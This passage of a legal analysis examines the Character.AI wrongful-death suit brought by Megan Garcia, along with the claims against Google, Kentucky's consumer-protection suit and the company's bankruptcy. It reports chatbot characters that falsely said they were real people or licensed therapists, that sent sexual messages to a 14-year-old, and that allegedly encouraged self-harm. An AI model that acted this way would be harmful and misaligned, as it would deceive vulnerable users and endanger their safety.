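The amount of use doesn't settle the matter either. By 2023 the app had nearly two million daily users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it, according to a September 2025 court filing that Garcia gave to a Senate subcommittee (Garcia 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). A product can cause a rare harm even if most users are unaffected, but Garcia would have needed to explain why Setzer was so vulnerable and whether the company should have expected to have users like him.

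The therapist's opinion could have helped either side. A defence expert could have argued that the diagnosed anxiety and mood disorder were independent causes of Setzer's death, while Garcia argued that the app produced the symptoms behind the diagnosis. The therapist did not know about the app, so the opinion does not show which view is right. It could equally have supported an argument that social media was to blame.

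The last conversation is the strongest of the three facts because it took place just before Sewell's death and concerned what he was about to do. But the messages that Garcia has made public are about coming home and do not mention death. A defence could have argued that Sewell had already made his decision, and that a reader without the background would have seen only a fantasy romance. The strength of that argument would depend largely on the earlier chats about suicide and on whether the model still had access to them that evening.

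Those earlier chats are also open to dispute. ABA Journal prints a longer version of the reply in which, by Garcia's account, the Daenerys Character dismissed Sewell's doubts. The longer version begins by telling him not to talk that way, so a defence could have described it as a clumsy attempt to discourage him, though that is a strained reading of the whole message. The Character had also just asked him directly whether he was considering suicide, and an exchange that explicit should have been easy for an automatic safety system to detect.

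The public record of the last evening is incomplete. Garcia told the senators that Sewell had made other "heartbreaking statements" to the chatbot in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers had reviewed them, but she had not been allowed to see them because Character Technologies claimed them as confidential trade secrets. Those statements could matter more to causation than anything in the complaint, and might help either side.

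A defence could also have pointed to the previous week, when Sewell told a teacher that he wanted to be expelled and his phone was then confiscated. But the confiscation also cut him off from the app, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the attachment Garcia blames on the company.

Sewell's own part in the chats would probably have come up too. According to the September 2025 filing, he created Characters that produced sexual exchanges and messages encouraging self-harm. Humanoid Liability's *Character.AI Wrongful Death & Self-Harm Litigation*, an anonymous legal-marketing page, reports that the company acknowledged some explicit text "was written by the user" through the editing feature, but does not say where. James Gatto, a technology lawyer whom ABA Journal interviewed, expects liability to vary by case, depending on "a user issue" and whether the company had safeguards.

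Florida juries divide fault by percentage. Under a state law passed in March 2023, anyone more than half to blame for their own harm recovers no damages. A jury would have judged Sewell's conduct by what is reasonable for a child his age. Garcia could have argued that talking intimately with a romantic Character was how the company expected people to use the app.

To settle these disputes, both sides would have needed the company's complete logs, including the original versions of the edited replies. Time-stamped records could show whether Sewell's use rose before or after his mood fell. A record of the text the model received on the last evening would show whether that text included his earlier statements about suicide. Internal reports about other suicidal users would be evidence of what the company could foresee.

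Expert witnesses would have had to show that companion chatbots can contribute to suicide in teenagers, using methods reliable enough for a federal judge to admit. They would also have had to show that one contributed to Sewell's death, using his medical and school records, his journals and interviews with people who knew him. In September 2025 his parents' lawyers described discovery, which had a deadline of 4 May 2026, as "far from complete". The parties settled four months before that deadline.

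### What the wrongful-death claim added

Florida's Wrongful Death Act lets a family recover for a death only if the dead person could have sued over the same conduct had he lived. Garcia's wrongful-death claim therefore incorporated her product, negligence and distress claims. It survived the May 2025 order, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported, although Conway did not analyse it separately. In July 2025 Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., joined the suit as a second plaintiff.

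Garcia spread her family's losses over three counts, which do not match the Act very well.

| Count | Main losses Garcia listed | Treatment under the Wrongful Death Act |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful death | Subscription fees, therapy, costs of school disruption, punitive damages | Covers medical expenses due to the injury; does not list subscription or school costs; Florida allows punitive damages only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
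| Survivor action | Lost support and services, mental pain and suffering, medical and funeral expenses | Covers all of these for the parents of a child who has died |
| Loss of consortium | The child's companionship, society and love; mental anguish; medical costs | Covers parents' mental pain and medical costs, but does not list a child's companionship as a separate loss for parents |

The name of the second count, "survivor action," is misleading because it suggests a survival action, which normally continues the dead person's claim for his own injuries. The losses Garcia listed under it are almost word for word those that the Act gives to surviving relatives, so the count makes sense as part of the wrongful-death claim and adds little as a separate one. Section 768.20 of the Act rules out a survival action when the injury caused the death, so Garcia could not have recovered for Sewell's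 death and also pursued his personal-injury claim. She could have used a true survival action as a fallback in case a jury found that the app had harmed Sewell but not caused his death.

Some of Garcia's other requests would have conflicted with the Act more directly. At the end of her complaint, she asked for compensation for Sewell's own pain and suffering, his lost enjoyment of life and his future earnings. The Act compensates relatives for their own suffering but not for the dead person's. It also does not let the estate of a child with no spouse or children recover what he would have saved as an adult. The consortium count was doubtful too, because Florida's Supreme Court has recognised this claim for parents of a child left permanently and totally disabled, while the Act governs deaths.

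### The dismissed distress claim

Conway rejected only one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was intentional or reckless, was extreme and outrageous, and caused severe distress. Garcia based this claim on her own distress at losing her son. She alleged that the defendants had released the app without adequate safeguards, targeted children and used their data recklessly.

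Conway's first reason was that the conduct was not outrageous in the legal sense. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had held that such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's interactions were through electronic devices. She also cited a federal appeals court's view that, under Florida law, obscene comments and verbal invitations for sex are not enough. This reason is questionable because "typically" leaves room for exceptions, and months of sexual messages to a 14-year-old could well be one.

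Conway's second reason was stronger. Even if the conduct was outrageous, the defendants directed it at Sewell, and a parent can recover for conduct aimed at her child only if she was present when it happened. Conway relied on a Florida case in which parents lost their claim because they were not present when someone sexually abused their daughter and learned of it only later. Garcia was at home on Sewell's last evening, but by her own account she knew nothing of the messages until after his death. Conway dismissed the claim without allowing Garcia to amend it.

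## Deception, the use of Sewell's data, and the case against Google

Two of Garcia's claims could have succeeded even if a jury had found that the app did not cause her son's death. She accused the defendants of misleading users, in breach of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA). She also accused them of unjust enrichment, meaning keeping money and personal data that they should in fairness return. Neither claim was likely to bring large damages, but the unjust enrichment claim led to her most ambitious request, for a court order forcing the company to delete its models.

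### Characters that said they were real

A plaintiff suing under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) must show a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation, and actual damages. An act is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The plaintiff must also show that it affected the consumer in the case. If the claim resembles fraud, Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the complaint to state exactly what was said, who said it, when and where, how it misled the consumer, and what the defendants gained.

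Garcia alleged that many Characters, perhaps most, insist they are real people when asked. Her clearest example comes from her lawyers' August 2024 test. The tester asked a Character called Mental Health Helper whether she was a real doctor, and the reply included "I am a real person, I'm not a bot". But Garcia does not describe any chat in which Sewell asked a Character the same thing.

Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that Garcia had given enough detail to satisfy Rule 9(b). This was generous, because the passages she quoted describe what Characters generally do, without mentioning a date or a particular conversation.

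The company could point to its on-screen disclaimer that everything Characters say is made up. Read literally, this covers a Character's claim to be human. The company also had a help page for users who wondered whether a person was typing the replies. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a state lawsuit over the app, quotes the page as saying that Characters are "good at pretending to be real". The page helps the company because it told users the truth, but it also suggests that the company knew some of them were confused.

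A young user probably gives the Characters' denials more weight than the disclaimer. If he seriously asks whether he is talking to a person, the disclaimer has not convinced him, and the false answer comes from a Character he may already trust.

It is harder to show that Sewell himself was deceived. Garcia alleged that he was too immature to understand that Daenerys was not real, and Conway accepted this for the purposes of her ruling. His journal entry about both of them getting depressed supports Garcia's allegation. But he wrote under invented names such as Aegon and Daenero and could apparently edit the Characters' replies, which is hard to reconcile with believing that a human was sending them. He may have known that Daenerys was software and still believed that she had feelings. If so, a truthful answer about whether she was human might not have weakened his attachment.

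Garcia's listed damages were the costs of the subscription, therapy, the ambulance and hospital, and Sewell's troubles at school. But FDUTPA excludes claims for personal injury or death, so even if she had won this claim completely, she might have recovered little more than the subscription fees. Conway's order does not discuss the exclusion.

### Characters presented as therapists

Garcia identified two such Characters in Sewell's chats, "Therapist" and "Are You Feeling Lonely". Her lawyers also took screenshots of a "licensed CBT [cognitive behavioural therapy] therapist" with at least 27.4 million chats by August 2024. Garcia alleged, on information and belief, that the company had never tested whether such Characters performed as well as licensed therapists, and had hired no therapists to check.

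Shazeer told an interviewer in 2023 that users spoke of "a video game character who is now my new therapist". The remark helps Garcia show that he knew people used the app as a therapist, but it also suggests that those users understood what they were talking to.

A false statement about holding a licence in some ways supports a deception claim better than a fictional queen's statement that she is real, because it is easy to check and people may rely on it for their health. Garcia compared it to the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 action against DoNotPay, which sold AI legal help without testing whether it worked as well as a lawyer.

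Judge Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist Characters were licensed. Conway counted their labels as deceptive conduct, but relied on the app's humanlike design to find that deception had affected him. To show that the labels had also affected him, Garcia would have needed evidence such as a chat in which he asked about a Character's qualifications or followed its advice because of them.

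A state may not need that evidence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. The state asked a court to stop the unlicensed practice of medicine. That claim concerns the chatbot's conduct, regardless of what any user believed.

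### The fees, the data and the complaint's arithmetic

To prove unjust enrichment in Florida, a plaintiff must show that she gave the defendant a benefit, that the defendant knowingly accepted and kept it, and that keeping it would be unfair. Garcia claimed two benefits on Sewell's behalf. One was his premium subscription, which probably cost him no more than about $50 in total. The other was his personal data, including his most private conversations, which she said the company used to train its model.

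Garcia inferred from the company's finances that its greatest value lay in users' data. Running the app cost about $30 million a month. She believed that it had about 139,000 subscribers, who at $10 a month each would have brought in roughly $1.4 million. Yet investors had valued the company at $1 billion, and Google later made a deal worth $2.7 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that subscriptions did not cover the app's costs. Investors often fund years of losses hoping that a company will grow and find a way to charge more, and Shazeer said in May 2023 that subscriptions were only a start. Garcia herself also alleges in the complaint that building models let the founders pursue artificial general intelligence and made them more valuable to large technology companies. Google reportedly paid Shazeer between $750 million and $1 billion for his share and hired him back,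 so his expertise probably accounted for much of the price.

The evidence that the data had some value is better. According to the complaint, the company described a "closed-loop strategy" of feeding chats back into training. The bankruptcy does not settle how much the data was worth. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports a bid far below the 2024 deal, but Disney's offer covers only some of the assets, and Google had already hired away the founders and licensed the technology. Garcia had to prove that Sewell's data was a benefit and that keeping it was unfair, not that data explained the whole valuation.

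The defendants replied that Sewell had received the premium features in return. An unjust enrichment claim normally fails if the defendant gave adequate value for the benefit, or if a contract already covers the matter. Garcia disputed that any contract existed and cancelled any that Sewell had made as a minor. Conway let the claim proceed because she was not ready to decide whether access to the app was adequate value, or whether Sewell's data was an "extra" outside the user agreement.

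The "extra" argument is difficult because the company's terms of service gave it a permanent licence to "exploit, commercialize and otherwise use" what users wrote. Garcia's better argument was that when she cancelled the contract, the licence ended too.

Google argued that it had received nothing directly from Sewell. In a May 2025 order, Conway partly agreed, rejecting the theory that Google had benefited by gaining access to models trained on users' data. But Garcia also alleged that Google had access to the data itself, including Sewell's. Conway found that allegation sufficient at this stage, while acknowledging that discovery might disprove it.

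### The remedies, from tracing data to deleting models

Garcia proposed five remedies for unjust enrichment, listed here in her order of increasing severity.

| Remedy | What the company would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trace past data | Tell the court how it collected minors' data, which models it trained on the data, and who else received it | Records may be incomplete, and some minors gave false ages |
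| Track future data | Label minors' data and let outsiders examine how the company uses it | Outside checks could expose private chats |
| Limit use | Restrict the use of minors' data for training, new features, advertising and subscriptions | The company must know which users are minors |
| Filter and retrain | Screen users' messages and the model's replies for self-harm content, and withdraw or retrain models that keep producing it | Filters miss some harmful text and block some harmless text |
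| Algorithmic disgorgement | Delete models built with improperly obtained data | The data's influence spreads through a model and into later versions |

Algorithmic disgorgement is drastic because engineers cannot simply remove one child's chats from a trained model. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers, and each conversation may affect many of them. The surest way to remove the chats' influence is to discard the model and train another without them, which is expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is hard to verify that these remove everything.

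Garcia also ranked deletion as the easiest remedy to administer. That is true of erasing a single known file, but here a court would first have needed the tracing remedy to identify which models had used minors' data. Google held a licence to the company's model, and by late 2024 Character Technologies had begun building on models made by others. The court would have had to decide whether a deletion order could apply to Google's copy, and whether it covered new models the company had adjusted using old chats.

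The remedy had a precedent. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission required the operator of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from young children without parental consent. But that order came from a settlement with a federal agency, and a private plaintiff complaining about one child's data would have had more trouble justifying the deletion of a model that millions of people used. Filters and limits on minors' data were more proportionate requests. Conway did not have to rule on any of these requests at this stage.

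### How Google was involved

According to Garcia, Shazeer and De Freitas tried to release LaMDA, their chatbot model at Google, to the public in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They left that November to found Character Technologies. In an April 2023 interview quoted by the Kentucky Attorney General, Shazeer said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster.

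In May 2023 the company agreed to use Google Cloud, which supplied the specialised chips that ran its model. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In the $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, Google got a non-exclusive licence to the model and rehired both founders and several other employees.

The cloud agreement matters most to the injury claims because it covered most of the time Sewell used the app. The 2024 deal came after his death, so it could not have contributed to it, but it is relevant to who profited from users' data.

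Garcia alleged, on information and belief, that the founders left Google to develop the technology outside its safety rules, and that everyone involved understood this. The sequence of events fits such a plan, but it also fits two engineers leaving a cautious employer that later paid to get them back. Her complaint cites reports that Character Technologies sought partnerships with Google's rivals, which counts against the idea that the founders always planned to return to Google.

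### Google as the maker of a component

Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. Google replied that Character.AI contained no proprietary Google components and that Google had not helped to integrate any. A spokesman later told Reuters that Google had played no role in developing the products (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

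Conway agreed with Google that the company would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that engineers first built the app's underlying model at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property. Conway relied on the cloud agreement when considering Google's part in building the model into the app, because Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

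This part of the ruling is weak. Renting out the computers that run a model is different from helping to design an app around it, and Conway herself cited a case in which a company that designed car seats with the carmaker had not done enough to be liable. Garcia's complaint also quotes Character Technologies describing its models as "built and trained from the ground up". To win, Garcia would probably have needed to prove that the founders took code or a trained model with them when they left Google, not just the knowledge of how to build one.

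### Google as an accomplice

Garcia's other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires a wrong by someone else, actual knowledge of that wrong, and substantial help in committing it. Recklessness about the wrong is not enough, and neither is providing an ordinary business service.

Google denied that it knew of any wrongdoing or substantially helped with it. It also argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict-liability wrong, because a manufacturer can be liable without knowing of the defect. Conway answered that Google could still have known of the defect, even though Garcia did not have to prove that Character Technologies did.

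In considering what Google knew, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida relied on Garcia's allegations that Google had identified dangers in LaMDA in internal reports and that the founders had built Character.AI on that model. Judge Conway compared this to a case in which a bank's fraud investigator had examined a swindler's accounts. The comparison is loose because the bank had examined the accounts used in the fraud, whereas Google had studied its own model before Character.AI existed. Documents showing that Google had reviewed the app, perhaps before investing, would have been much stronger evidence.

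Garcia had a stronger case that Google had substantially helped Character Technologies. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to hold social media companies responsible for terrorists who had used their platforms like any other users. But Conway reasoned that Google had adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs and had a close relationship with the company.

### Jurisdiction over the founders

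Shazeer and De Freitas live in California, and Garcia conceded that Florida's usual rules gave the court no power over them. She relied instead on the alter-ego exception, which treats a company and its owners as one. It applies only if the owners controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and caused the injury by doing so.

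Garcia's amended complaint never used the term "alter ego", but it alleged that the founders directed the company, wrote much of its model, and had founded it to avoid Google's safety rules. The founders' sworn statements did not address the alter ego theory because, they said, they had not realised she was making it. Conway therefore gave Garcia time to gather evidence and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days. Garcia would have had difficulty meeting the theory's first requirement, since a company that had raised $193 million from investors was probably more than an extension of its founders. The parties settled before the court ruled on the renewed objection.

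### Kentucky's consumer-protection suit

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and both its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the parties in Garcia's case announced their settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes it as the first lawsuit by a state against an AI chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General did not sue Google, and alleged that the defendants were one another's alter egos.

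Many of the allegations in Kentucky's lawsuit resemble Garcia's, including therapist Characters, poor age checks and a product that exploited children's trust. But the state is suing on behalf of the public under its consumer-protection law, so it does not have to prove what caused one child's death. It is seeking a court order against deceptive practices and $2,000 per count, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

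Kentucky also accuses the company of reusing people's data to adjust its model and concealing how it used children's data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky attorney general files lawsuit against Character AI*. This resembles Garcia's enrichment claim, but Kentucky doesn't need to put a price on one boy's chats. Part of the case relies on a state data-protection act that took effect only on 1 January, The Record reported, so that part probably covers very little of the company's earlier conduct.

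The complaint is mistaken about what the founders knew when they left Google. It alleges that Google decided against releasing LaMDA after an engineer publicly called the model sentient in June 2022, and that the founders then left despite knowing of these concerns. They had left seven months earlier, so they could not have learned of the controversy while working at Google, though they could have read about it before their app launched that September.

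On 7 October 2026 Kentucky filed an unredacted version, which describes chats from 2025 in which Characters allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. Horwitz reported that the circumstances of the chats were unclear, although the state says that some of the users were children. One example comes from a message a user sent to the company's help centre in March 2025, which is evidence that the company received a warning. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026), a reporter tried the app after the company had added safeguards and could not reproduce the behaviour. That test of a later version is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025.

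The company filed for bankruptcy five days after the unredacted filing. Bankruptcy automatically freezes most lawsuits against a company, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automatic stay*. US law generally exempts a state's action to enforce its regulations, but not the collection of money penalties, so Kentucky may be able to continue seeking a court order. No ruling on whether the exemption covers its suit has been reported.

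Kentucky also joined other states in a notice to the bankruptcy court on 14 October. The notice reserves their right to object to a sale but does not object to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The 40 attorneys general want protection for users' private chats and worry that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).
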